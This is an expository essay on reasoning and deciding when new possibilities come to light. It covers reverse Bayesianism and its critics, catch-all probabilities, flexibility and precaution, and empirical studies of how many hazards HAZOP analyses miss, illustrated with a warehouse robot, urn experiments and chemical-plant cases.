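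Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2018), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive the rule from preferences. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, and that if two options differ only in the old states, the agent ranks them the same way as before. Imagine that the robot's owner shares the robot's beliefs and can choose between a ticket that pays 10 if the aisle is clear and one that pays 40 if there is a pallet. Each is worth 8 on average, so the owner is indifferent. Neither ticket pays anything if there is a spill, so thinking of spills gives the owner no reason to prefer one. The owner can remain indifferent only if they still believe a clear aisle is four times as likely as a pallet.

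The rule does not determine the 0.1 given to spills. Giving spills 0.5 and the old possibilities 0.4 and 0.1 would satisfy it just as well. For a hazard, the probability of the new possibility is often the number that matters most. Suppose a trip on the short route is worth 10 with a clear aisle, 5 with a pallet in the way and −100 with a spill. The robot valued the route at 9 before it thought of spills. If it now gives spills a probability q, the route is worth 9 − 109q. The long route is worth 8, so the robot should switch if q is above about 0.9%. Reverse Bayesianism determines how to divide the remaining probability between the old possibilities, but not whether q is above that threshold.

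The original rule also assumed that discoveries never refute anything. Karni and colleagues dropped this assumption because of cases like the Michelson–Morley experiment, which compared the speed of light in perpendicular directions to detect motion through the aether, a substance thought to fill space. It found no difference, and physicists had to give up some old possibilities as well as add new ones. Under the revised rule, an agent may reduce the probability of an old possibility to zero, and the remaining old possibilities keep their ratio. If three theories have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a discovery refutes the last and suggests a new one with probability 0.04, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.36. Karni and colleagues justify this by saying that evidence can falsify a hypothesis but can at most support one statistically. The revised rule still does not let a discovery change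 the ratio between two old possibilities unless it refutes one of them.

### When a new idea favours an old one

Steele and Stefánsson argue that awareness growth can change those ratios even when nothing has been refuted. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely to you, relative to the possibility that they are just good friends.

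Some made-up numbers show how this can be reasonable. Before that evening, you thought there was a 10% chance of an affair and a 90% chance that they were just friends. You would have put the chance of a secret visit at 90% if they were having an affair, but only 1% if they were friends with nothing to hide. After the visit, the odds on an affair are 0.1 × 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.01, or ten to one. Once you think of the party, you see that friends may also have something to hide, and you raise the 1% to 10%. The odds are now even, whereas reverse Bayesianism would have kept them at ten to one. The party changes the ratio because it is one of the things that friends might be planning, which makes a secret visit more likely if they are just friends.

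Defenders of the rule could say that you first became aware of the party, keeping the odds at ten to one, and then revised the odds in a separate step. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing would prompt this second step, because you received no further evidence after thinking of the party. They allow that the rule may be right in the more limited setting it was meant for, where each new state excludes all the old ones.

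They therefore considered restricting the rule to pairs of possibilities between which the new one is neutral. A new possibility is neutral between two others if it is incompatible with both, or if supposing it true would leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Mahtani (2020) argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that no such restriction will work, using two cases that have the same structure but call for different answers.

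In one case, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear someone singing in the shower and give the landlord and Bob a probability of 0.5 each. Then you realize there may be another tenant. It seems natural to take some probability from both the landlord and Bob.

In the other, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You think tails always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion 0.5 each. You then learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on tails instead. The probability you give Stonehenge should come entirely from the lion, because the coin is still fair. The table uses 0.2 for each new possibility.

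| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

The restricted rule gives the right answer for the singer. For the coin, it requires heads and the lion to stay equally probable, because Stonehenge is incompatible with both. Each would fall to 0.4, and you would believe that a fair coin had a 60% chance of landing tails. The unrestricted rule is worse, because it also requires tails and the lion to stay equally probable, as they were at the start, which would give Stonehenge a probability of zero.

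Mahtani concludes that the probabilities you were conscious of can't determine what you should believe afterwards, because they were the same in both cases. Something else in your state of mind must make the difference, such as an unconscious attitude towards the new possibility. Her evidence is how surprised you would be to learn that the singer was another tenant. You would hardly be surprised on a first visit to what looks like shared housing, but you would be astonished if you were a close friend who had stayed there many times. The possibility of another tenant hadn't crossed your mind in either case, so a theory on which you had no attitude towards it can't explain the difference.

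Part of the difference between her cases may have a simpler explanation. You assigned 0.5 to heads because you knew the coin was fair, and new engravings don't change that. But you assigned 0.5 to the landlord by counting the people who might be singing, and you have just found that you may have miscounted. A robot that stored only its probabilities, without the reasons for them, could not tell these situations apart.

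### Splitting an old possibility

Richard Bradley, a philosopher who adopted the rule in his book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), distinguishes two kinds of awareness growth. In an expansion, the agent adds a possibility that excludes all the old ones. Someone who has considered only cloud, rain, snow and sun may think of mist, and should then keep the ratios between the old probabilities. In a refinement, the agent splits a possibility it already had. Someone who gave cold and cloudy weather a probability of 0.2 may realise that such weather could be humid or dry, and should divide the 0.2 between the two. Bradley argues that finding one's categories too coarse is no reason to change how likely one thinks they are.

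Each part of this advice fits one of Mahtani's cases. Stonehenge splits tails, and the other tenant looks more like an addition to the landlord and Bob. But each case can also be described the other way, since the other tenant splits "a tenant is singing" and Stonehenge is an addition to heads and the lion. Bradley's rule applies to all these descriptions, so it needs a way to choose between them.

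A defender might say that before you thought of the other tenant, "a tenant is singing" was a different proposition, meaning only that Bob was singing. Mahtani warns that if every new idea replaced the old propositions, the rule would have no old ratios left to preserve. Steele and Stefánsson raise a similar objection about their own examples.

Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, also counts Roussos (2021) and the philosopher Chloé de Canson among the rule's defenders. According to de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, Roussos uses work on inquiry to make precise the idea that an agent's space of possibilities depends on what it is considering. This might help with the coin if the agent is asking only whether it will land heads or tails. The agent would still need a reason to treat that question as basic, rather than the question of who is singing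 or which picture will show.

De Canson's paper is about how to represent awareness growth and does not address the dispute over the ratios. In its example, someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and thinks that it may be a novel or a collection of poems. Most writers would treat short stories as a new possibility outside the old ones. De Canson argues that the recipient already had a third possibility, that the book was something other than a novel or poems. This kind of possibility is known as a catch-all. On learning about short stories, the recipient splits the catch-all into "short stories" and "something else still", so on this view all awareness growth is refinement.

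Suppose the recipient had given 0.5 to a novel, 0.3 to poems and 0.2 to anything else. The recipient might then give short stories 0.05 of the 0.2, leaving 0.15 for anything else and the probabilities of a novel and poems unchanged. The probability of a new possibility comes from the amount reserved for anything else. The robot could similarly have given 0.72 to a clear aisle, 0.18 to a pallet and 0.1 to anything else, and later used part of the 0.1 for spills.

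Many philosophers have rejected catch-alls because they see no sensible way to assign a probability to a possibility nobody can describe. De Canson replies that an agent may know a good deal about such a possibility. If the person who gave the book loves experimental writing, the book may well be neither a novel nor poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may have good reason to expect that a theory nobody has formulated yet will replace the current ones. But the recipient of the book may know exactly what novels and poems are and have no idea which is more likely.

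De Canson also argues that catch-alls are unavoidable for anyone who accepts standard probability theory and takes the state space to cover every possibility. An agent that considers rain must also consider no rain, and one that considers a novel or poems must also consider neither. This is a good reply to the claim that catch-alls are illegitimate, but it doesn't help an agent that gave its catch-all probability zero. If the robot had divided all its probability between a clear aisle and a pallet, spills would still get probability zero when it split the remainder.

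Mahtani's view is partly similar. If you had unconsciously assigned some probability to Stonehenge all along and then saw such a coin, ordinary conditionalisation could explain your new beliefs. She admits that this doesn't cover possibilities that simply occur to people, since they then change their minds without new evidence.

### Doubting the old probabilities

An agent may not be fully confident in its old probabilities. Schipper shows that even slight doubt can make it appear to break the ratio rule while following it. The agent has several candidate sets of probabilities, called priors, and a degree of confidence in each. It acts on the one it is most confident in, a procedure adapted from the economist Pietro Ortoleva. When it becomes aware of something new, it extends every prior while preserving the old ratios, then again picks the one it is most confident in.

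Suppose a robot acts on whichever prior it is most confident in. It is 90% confident in a prior that makes a clear aisle and a pallet equally likely, and 10% confident in one that makes a clear aisle twice as likely as a pallet, so it acts on the equal prior. It then becomes aware that the floor may be wet, whether or not there is a pallet. The ratio rule doesn't fix how likely a wet floor is, so the robot considers ten ways of extending the equal prior, with 9% confidence in each. It considers only one way of extending the other prior, which keeps the full 10%. The robot is now most confident in that extension, so it acts as if a clear aisle were twice as likely as a pallet. An outsider would see the ratio change from 1:1 to 2:1. If the equal prior has enough possible extensions, the same thing can happen however small the robot's initial confidence in the other prior was.

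The switch depends on picking a single prior. If the robot averaged its priors, weighted by its confidence in them, it would put the chance of a clear aisle at 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 52%, both before and after the skid. Schipper offers the procedure more as an extension of reverse Bayesianism than as an objection to it, for experiences that make people reconsider how they formed their old beliefs. A robot that has just skidded might take that as a sign that it knew less about the warehouse than it thought, including about the pallets.

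### What people do

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested the ratio rule in two experiments. In the first, participants watched 20 draws, with replacement, from an urn. The urn held 24 balls worth 80 tokens (€4) each and 36 worth 190 tokens (€9.50) each, but the experimenters did not reveal these numbers. Participants stated the probability of each prize and the lowest price at which they would sell a draw. Their probabilities could add up to less than 1, which left room for a prize they hadn't seen.

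The experimenters then produced a second urn that they had kept hidden, added its contents to the first, and asked the same questions again. The surprise was a high prize for some participants and a low one for others. The experimenters had also told some participants beforehand that new prizes might be added.

The two original prizes were still in the urn in a ratio of two to three, so participants had good reason to preserve the ratio between their probabilities. If the experimenters had added 20 balls with a new prize, for example, the original prizes' true probabilities would have fallen from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.45. Becker and colleagues found no systematic departure from the rule in either group.

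Before the surprise, participants on average gave zero probability to any prize they had not seen, and this was true even of those who had been warned that new prizes might come. After the surprise, the warned participants began to allow for further unseen prizes. Throughout the experiment, they also asked higher prices for a draw than the unwarned participants did, which Becker and colleagues interpret as hope about the unknown outweighing fear. We may learn little about hazards from this, since an unknown prize could at worst be small.

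In the second experiment, participants drew coloured marbles one at a time without being told which colours were possible. This time the experimenters asked directly for the probability of "any other possible outcome". Participants lowered this probability as they drew more marbles, but after 30 draws about a third of them still expected a new colour. Their revisions again tended to follow the ratio rule, even though they made well-known mistakes when applying Bayes' rule to ordinary evidence.

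The published version of the study, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), adds a situation in which the old arrangement may have been replaced. In that situation, participants eventually abandoned their old model for a completely different one. People seem to preserve the old ratios when they can see that part of the old world is still there, and to give them up when it may have gone. This finding fits the urn better than it fits many accidents, because after a skid nobody can check that the old conditions still hold in the way one can check that the old balls are still in an urn.

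A new possibility could also change people's attitude to risk. In the first experiment, prices for a draw rose after a high prize appeared and fell after a low one. This alone doesn't show a change in attitude, since the draw had become more or less valuable. Ma and Schipper (2017) tested more directly whether becoming aware of additional outcomes in some lotteries changed people's risk preferences. According to Schipper, they could not reject the hypothesis that these preferences stayed the same.

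The result matters for the ratio rule because Karni and Vierø's original theory assumed stable risk preferences. Other economists later proved that this assumption follows from the rest of the theory, so evidence against it would be evidence against the whole theory. But failing to detect a change does not show that there was none, and Ma and Schipper called their result preliminary. Schipper also notes that their participants learned only of extra lottery outcomes and had no experience, such as a serious accident, that might have changed their outlook.

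## How to decide when something may have been left out

A robot that has skidded on a spill it never thought of has reason to suspect that its table is missing other hazards. It could add a column for "something else", but it would need the probability q that something unlisted happens on the short route and the utility v of the trip if it does, and it has no obvious way to find either. The short route is then worth 10(1 − q) + qv. If we assume for now that nothing unlisted can happen on the long route, which is worth 8, the robot should take the long route once q exceeds about 1.8% if v is −100, or 10% if v is −10.

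### The probability of something else

Most of the debate about q concerns scientific theories, where the catch-all is the possibility that nobody has thought of the true theory. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, considers how someone might set its probability. Scientists can judge a new theory's initial plausibility partly by its simplicity and scope, but only once they know what the theory is. They can also ask what odds they would accept on it, but someone offered a bet on the seventh theory from now may decline. As de Canson noted, the failure of many past theories gives some guidance in physics. Romanovskiy doubts that anything similar always helps with smaller questions, such as whether syphilis came to Europe from the Americas.

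New evidence causes a further problem, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. If Mary takes a pregnancy test, the alternative to "pregnant" is "not pregnant", and the probability of a positive result if she is not pregnant is the test's false-positive rate. But an agent can't work out how probable a particle detector's reading would be under a physical theory that nobody has formulated.

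Romanovskiy reports that Steele and Stefánsson have a more basic doubt, because they find it unclear what a catch-all would mean to the person using it. This may be less of a problem for hazards than for theories. The robot can't describe the unlisted event, but after a failed trip its owner can check whether the cause was on the list.

Even a well-chosen reserve of probability may run out. The philosopher John Earman pointed out that if each new theory's probability comes out of the reserve, later theories are assigned less and less. If the robot reserves 10% and assigns half of what is left to each newly discovered hazard, the tenth is assigned about 0.01%, however common it is. Earman also objected that this scheme leaves the probabilities of older theories unchanged, whereas Einstein's special theory of relativity made its rivals less probable.

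Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn answer both objections by leaving the catch-all's probability unspecified. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella. She thinks each has a 20% chance of testing positive if the restaurant breaks the hygiene rules and a 1% chance if it follows them. All five test positive. If the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, rule-breaking is now 0.2⁵ / 0.01⁵, or 3.2 million, times as probable as compliance. But the result was unlikely under both, so she thinks of a third explanation, that her test kit is contaminated and every dish would test positive. She gives this hypothesis a prior as if she had considered it from the start. If its prior equals that of rule-breaking, contamination is 1 / 0.2⁵, or 3,125, times as probable as rule-breaking after the tests.

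The inspector can make these comparisons because the catch-all's probability cancels out of each ratio. She can't work out from them how probable contamination is, since some fourth explanation might be better still. Ratios may be enough for choosing between theories, but the robot needs to know whether q is above 1.8%, and it can't determine that from ratios between listed hazards.

Michael Strevens, another philosopher, argues for including a catch-all despite these difficulties. Someone who gives their listed possibilities a total probability of 100% should be willing to bet everything they own that the list is complete. Romanovskiy replies, drawing on Frank Ramsey, that the offer of a bet may change a person's opinions. Anyone offered this bet will start to wonder what is missing, and can then add a catch-all and refuse. Strevens's argument therefore applies only to people who have already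 considered whether their list is complete.

De Canson argues for a general rule that if only observation could settle a claim, nobody who hasn't made the observation should be certain of it. The claim that a list of hazards is complete is usually of this kind. Romanovskiy replies that a probability of 1 can be a working assumption, which people drop when something new turns up, and concludes that nobody has shown that a catch-all is always necessary. That reply is reasonable for someone wondering which restaurant their partner has booked, but less reassuring in the robot's case, because the robot may lose 100 before it drops the assumption. The robot's designer can also get around Ramsey's point by including the catch-all in the table from the start.

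### Paying to keep options open

The economist David Kreps looked for signs of awareness of unawareness in people's choices, without first asking them for q or v. Suppose the robot's owner must decide today whether to keep the long route open tomorrow. The short route is better in every situation the owner can describe, so if no other situation could arise, keeping the long route open would be worth nothing. An owner who pays 0.5 to keep it open apparently suspects that the long route could be better in a situation they can't describe.

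Dekel and colleagues explain how Kreps formalised this preference for flexibility. A menu is the set of options an agent keeps for later. The agent behaves as if it had imagined several future states and would learn which one had occurred before choosing from the menu. The menu's value is the utility of its best option in each imagined state, summed over those states.

The paper's example has three options (c, d and e) and an agent that always prefers a longer menu. The table gives each option's utility in six states that the agent might have imagined.

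| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | State 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three options are worth 1, 2 and 3 if the agent has imagined only states 1 to 3. They are worth 3, 5 and 6 if it has imagined only states 4 to 6 (the menu of c and d, for example, is worth 2 + 2 + 1 = 5), and 4, 7 and 9 if it has imagined all six. The ranking of menus is the same in each case, so an observer can tell that the agent values flexibility but not whether it has imagined three states or six.

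Dekel and colleagues made the set of states unique by letting menus include lotteries over the options and assuming that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility in each state. This still doesn't determine the states' probabilities, because doubling all the utilities in a state has the same effect as doubling its probability. A preference for flexibility also doesn't prove that the agent suspects something unforeseen, because the owner might know exactly what could go wrong but be unable to write it into the robot's instructions.

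They also mention a more cautious rule, which values a menu by its worst imagined state. With states 1 to 3, every menu of one or two options is worth 0, and only the full menu is worth 1. An agent following this rule would see no value in adding a second option, but would value adding a third that left every imagined state covered.

### Putting the unknown into expected utility

Karni and Vierø, in *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014; final version 2017), infer both missing numbers from an agent's choices. In their theory, a state specifies what each available action would lead to. For example, a patient can take an old medicine or a new one, and knows of two possible results, success and failure. Karni and Vierø add a third, x, which means "none of the above". Each medicine can then have any of three results, so there are nine states.

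| | New medicine succeeds | New medicine fails | New medicine does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine succeeds | Described | Described | Partly described |
| Old medicine fails | Described | Described | Partly described |
| Old medicine does something else | Partly described | Partly described | Undescribed |

To find how probable the patient thinks a surprise is, an observer can offer her a known prize if one of the five states containing x occurs. If she values this bet exactly as much as a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of the same prize, she gives those five states a total probability of 10%.

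To find the utility of x, the observer can promise the agent whatever new result turns up. The observer can keep this promise only in the five states where something new turns up. Karni and Vierø therefore couldn't just add x to a standard theory, which asks agents to rank options that deliver each outcome for certain.

As in the usual formula, an option's value is the sum, over all nine states, of each state's probability times the utility of the option's result in that state. The only addition is u(x), the utility of x, which is higher for people who find the unknown exciting and lower for those who fear it.

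Suppose the patient values success at 10 and failure at 0. She expects no surprises from the old medicine and gives it a 70% chance of success, so it is worth 7 to her. She gives the new one an 80% chance of success, a 10% chance of failure and a 10% chance of some other outcome, x. If she values x at u(x), the new medicine is worth 8 + 0.1u(x). If u(x) is −20, it is worth 6 and she takes the old one. But if she could win money by betting on which medicine would succeed, she would bet on the new one. Karni and Vierø argue that these two choices together reveal awareness of unawareness, because a patient who had only success and failure in mind would take the medicine she thought more likely to succeed.

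u(x) represents an attitude and is not a prediction of any particular result. A mild rash and a fatal reaction both count as x until someone discovers them. The patient's choices can therefore be consistent even if she has badly misjudged what the new medicine might do.

Suppose doctors then discover that it can cause a rash. The rash is now a third known result, and x means "not success, failure or a rash". There are sixteen states, nine of them fully described. Karni and Vierø apply reverse Bayesianism separately to two groups. The four states that the patient could already describe keep their probabilities in the same ratios to one another. The five that she couldn't describe have each split into several states, and the total probabilities of those five sets also keep their ratios. The probability of the states that are still undescribed may fall, stay the same or rise, which Karni and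 Vierø call a decreasing, constant or increasing sense of ignorance. The table gives a possible example of each case.

| | Described before the discovery | Newly described | Still not fully described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 90% | – | 10% |
| After, with less sense of ignorance | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| After, with the same sense of ignorance | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| After, with more sense of ignorance | 80% | 5% | 15% |

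When explorers found a new region of the Earth, fewer were left to find, whereas biologists who discovered DNA's structure realized how much more they didn't know. Since the reserve can grow, it need not run out as Earman feared. But the theory allows all three responses and doesn't determine which one the patient's rash justifies.

### Planning for surprises

*An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the theory to a series of decisions. A patient planning years of treatment doesn't know which possible results she will learn about later, or how much they will matter to her, so she uses an estimate of her future utility. Because each discovery could lead to many others, one of Vierø's assumptions simplifies the unknown results so that the agent doesn't have too many possibilities to consider.

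The patient's plans are consistent looking forward, because she intends to carry them out. After a discovery, she may change them while still thinking the original plan was right given what she knew. Vierø applies this to investors who may discover kinds of business results they had never considered. Each discovery changes both what they do now and what they expect to do later, so asset prices vary more than they would without them.

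In a model by Halpern and colleagues, an agent that suspects its beliefs are incomplete may also seek surprises. The agent assigns each action a probability ξ of producing a surprise, and gives every surprise the same value, v*. An action is worth ξv* plus (1 − ξ) times the value it would have without a surprise. The agent revises ξ as it observes the results of its actions.

A day is worth 9 to the tribe with the dawn ritual if they perform it and, they believe, 0 if they don't. Suppose they value each day at 99% of the day before and expect no surprises from the ritual. Performing it forever is then worth 9 / 0.01 = 900. Skipping it once and then resuming is worth 0.99 × 900 = 891 if nothing surprising happens. If they think a surprise would be worth 10 a day from then on, or 1,000 in total, skipping is worth 891 + 109ξ, where ξ is the chance they assign to a surprise. They should skip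 the ritual once if that chance is more than about 8%. If they valued each day at only 90% of the day before, the chance would have to be more than about 47%.

A tribe that expected a surprise to be a disaster would set v* low and keep performing the ritual, so it would stay in its false steady state even though it suspected its beliefs were incomplete. As in the theories of Karni and Vierø, the agent has to supply its own estimates of how likely surprises are and what they are worth.

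### Past surprises and the case for precaution

An agent's own history can be evidence that it has left something out. In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2013) use this kind of evidence to defend precaution as a rule of thumb for people who may face unpleasant surprises. In related work on games, they show that, in standard logics of belief and awareness, a player cannot believe that there are propositions he is unaware of. They argue that his past experience and the limited awareness of others can still give him inductive support for this possibility. If he has often seen other players overlook moves that he noticed, he has reason to think that he overlooks some too.

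*Climate Change*, a paper on the website of a University of Queensland research group, explains how this could guide decisions. The agent can't assign probabilities to hazards it is unaware of. But if its past decisions have turned out badly because of possibilities it hadn't considered, it has evidence that "there may exist hazards I have not considered". Rules of thumb based on such experience then limit how the agent uses decision theory. For example, the robot might consider only routes with several hundred recorded trips and choose the one with the highest expected utility.

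Another theory by Grant and Quiggin, which Karni and Vierø summarise, takes precaution much further. Any option that might bring an unfavourable surprise ranks below every option that can bring no surprise, and any option that might bring a favourable one ranks above them all. The theory therefore doesn't need probabilities of surprises. But suppose the new medicine had a 99% chance of success and the old one 1%. If only the new one could bring an unfavourable surprise, a patient following this theory would have to take the old one. Karni and Vierø's patient could still take the new one, because she weighs the surprise by its probability.

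Past surprises support caution only if they were mostly bad. The officials who chose hydropower in Iceland overlooked a benefit of their choice, and participants in the urn experiment priced unknown prizes as if they expected good ones. The robot has better reason to expect mostly bad surprises, because a trip on the short route can go far worse than planned but hardly much better.

The cautious option may have unforeseen hazards too. Suppose we drop the assumption that nothing unlisted can happen on the long route, and give each route a 5% chance of an unlisted event that makes the trip worth −100. The short route is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 5 = 4.5 and the long route 0.95 × 8 − 5 = 2.6, so the robot should take the short one. To justify taking the long route as a precaution, we therefore need some reason to think that surprises are worse or more likely on the short one. A long accident-free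 record on the long route would be enough, but the robot's general tendency to overlook things would not, because it could have overlooked something on either route.

### When unknown consequences outweigh the known ones

The robot's owner cares only about a load and some shelves, which limits how much an unforeseen event can matter. Impartial altruists care about how their actions affect everyone, including people in the distant future. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that they therefore cannot compare their options.

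*Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni's later summary, divides the argument into three premises so that critics can identify where they disagree. According to one premise, to justify preferring option A to option B on impartial grounds, we would have to expect A to come out ahead if we could add up the expected value of all their possible consequences. DiGiovanni argues that we can't judge this by intuition, because we don't know precisely enough how to allow for factors we are unaware of. He proposes estimating an expected value that includes these factors, but thinks the estimates are too imprecise to rank the options.

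Suppose the foreseen consequences of charity A are better than those of charity B by 5, but the unforeseen ones could change that difference by anything from −50 to 50. The overall difference then lies between −45 and 55, so an altruist has no grounds for preferring either charity. DiGiovanni thinks we can't avoid this by assuming that the unforeseen consequences cancel out, because that assumption is more precise than our evidence allows.

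*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* replies that his standard concerns what a better-informed evaluator would conclude, which we may be able to learn indirectly. For example, if a good chess program recommends a move, a beginner can expect a chess master to prefer it too, without working out why. But we can trust the program because we have seen it win games, and nobody has a similar record of which charities turn out best over the whole future.

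Another, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that there is no clear line between understanding a decision well enough to trust a best guess and understanding it so poorly that one should suspend judgment. DiGiovanni recognises some version of this problem but thinks attempts to promote the impartial good are among the decisions we understand too poorly to trust a best guess. The objection makes it harder to say exactly when we should stop relying on best guesses, but it doesn't show that we understand the distant future well enough to trust our guesses about it.

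*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* accepts that the problem is serious but proposes starting from the reasons for and against particular actions. Someone might help a sick neighbour because the neighbour needs help, whatever the total effect on the world. This approach gives guidance by dropping the requirement to compare total consequences, so it won't satisfy an altruist who wants to know which action does the most good overall.

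DiGiovanni's argument would also apply if such an altruist kept their options open by saving the money to give away later, because whoever eventually spends it may do good or harm in ways that nobody foresees now.

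## Estimating how many hazards an analysis has missed

Engineers can compare the hazards they listed in advance with those that turned up later, and use the difference to estimate how many hazards a new list has probably missed. They can do this because a chemical company learns whether its plant catches fire, whereas an altruist may never learn how a donation affected the distant future.

### Searching with guidewords

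The best-known way to search a chemical plant for hazards is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which engineers at the British company ICI developed in the 1960s. A team goes through the plant's drawings one component at a time. For each component, the team combines guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. Each combination describes a deviation from how the component should work, and the team asks what could cause it and what its consequences would be.

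Suppose the warehouse keeps its solvent in a tank at the third bay and fills the tank through a hose from a delivery tanker. The table applies five guidewords to the flow through the hose.

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No solvent flows | A valve is closed | The pump overheats |
| More | Too much solvent flows | The driver leaves the pump running | The tank overflows into the aisle |
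| Less | Too little solvent arrives | The hose has split | Solvent leaks onto the floor |
| Reverse | Solvent flows back | The pump stops while the tank is higher than the tanker | The tanker overflows |
| Other than | A different liquid flows | The tanker has brought the wrong chemical | The two liquids react |

Nobody on the team needs to have thought of spills beforehand, because "more" and "less" both lead to one.

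For each listed hazard, the team estimates the likelihood and severity, chooses a safeguard, and works out the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguard in place. Suppose there are 100 deliveries a year, the driver overfills the tank on one in 50, and each overflow costs 100. The expected loss is 200 a year. A float switch that stops the pump in 95% of these cases reduces the expected loss to 10. The team then adds up the residual risks of all the listed hazards and compares the total with a limit.

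A hazard missing from the list adds nothing to this total. If a valve under the tank also leaks into the aisle three times a year, at the same cost per spill, the true expected loss is 310, but the team still calculates 10. Finding the leak would raise the calculated figure to 310 without making the warehouse more dangerous. A low total may therefore mean that a site is safe or that the team stopped looking too soon.

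Guidewords make the search more systematic, but the team still has to think of the causes and consequences. Pasman and Rogers note in *HAZOP* that brainstorming is so tiring that teams can only do it for half a day at a time, and that nobody can guarantee a team has reviewed every possibility. In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas traced omissions partly to the search procedure, which he found closer to a rule of thumb than to an algorithm.

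### What the lists left out

*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes a series of analyses of a new unit at the Danish company Grindsted Products. The unit separated methanol from a urethane product, and the main danger was a methanol fire. The team began with a HAZOP and then did an action error analysis, which takes each step in the operating instructions and asks what would happen if the operator did it too early, too late, on the wrong object or not at all. A 20-minute run through a checklist based on some 2,000 accidents followed, and a safety officer made the final checks. Together these analyses found about 200 significant hazards that were identifiable from the drawings.

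| Analyses completed | Share of those hazards found |
|---|---|
| HAZOP | 35% |
| HAZOP and action error analysis | 99% |
| Both, and the accident checklist | 99.5% |
| All of these, and the safety officer's checks | 100% |

The HAZOP missed so many partly because the team held it before the operating instructions were available, so the team had little reason to consider that an operator might open a valve by mistake or forget to close one. The last figure is necessarily 100%, because Taylor and colleagues could count only hazards that somebody had found. Starting up the unit revealed about twenty more that nobody could have identified from the drawings, which reduced the share found by the desk analyses to about 90%. Taylor and colleagues wrote their report immediately afterwards, so later years of operation may have reduced that share further.

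A team could raise the share of hazards it identifies by listing every far-fetched possibility. Taylor and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, the proportion of listed hazards that still looked significant once the unit was built, which was about 90%. By contrast, Pasman and Rogers report that only 10–30% of the scenarios generated by one automated HAZOP system were correct and useful.

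A team can miss hazards for different reasons, as the problems that appeared at start-up show. The residue left after distillation foamed, so the operators could not fill the waste drums in one go. The team could hardly have foreseen the foaming, and found it difficult to explain even afterwards. In another case, someone had overlooked that a pump should not start and stop at the same liquid level, so waves in the tank made it switch on and off repeatedly.

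The team had also considered some hazards and dismissed them. It had recognised that the product might freeze and block the condenser, but wrongly expected the cooling water to always stay above the product's freezing point. In the most alarming case, a single electronic fault could at any time open a valve at the bottom of the distillation kettle and release boiling methanol. The team had identified this problem during the design, but recorded it ambiguously and made other changes that seemed to reduce it. It discovered in the last days of testing that the danger remained.

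These cases call for different remedies. A better checklist might have caught the pump levels, and a clearer record might have kept the kettle valve from being forgotten, but only a trial was likely to reveal the foam. Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, similarly distinguishes undetected hazards from unappreciated ones, using accidents that the US Chemical Safety Board investigated. A missed hazard doesn't prove that the team was careless. *On the ability of process hazard analysis to identify accidents* (2003) warns that lawyers may argue negligence after an accident, although the analysis may have missed it for reasons other than poor work.

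Other researchers have worked back from accidents. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of incidents at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a databank. They judged which contributing factors four methods, including HAZOP and action error analysis, would have identified in a plant-wide study. The overall identification rate was 55%, with rates of 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the state of the plant were the hardest to find.

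These are judgements about hypothetical analyses, and knowing what had gone wrong may have made the factors seem easier to find. But actual analyses have not always done worse. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) cites experiments by Suokas in which HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports.

### Comparing two lists

A company can look for hazards its analysis missed, before they cause accidents, by asking a second team to analyse the same system. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) did this in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, at a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five staff worked from the same diagram of the service. One spent two hours asking "what if" about each step and listed 61 risks. The other spent six hours working out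 how each step could fail and listed 72.

If we count partial matches as half, the second group found 37% of the first group's risks, and the first found 32% of the second's. The first group's list had no full match for any of the 12 risks that the second group rated most serious and marked for further analysis. The groups had different members and amounts of time as well as different methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap was due to the methods.

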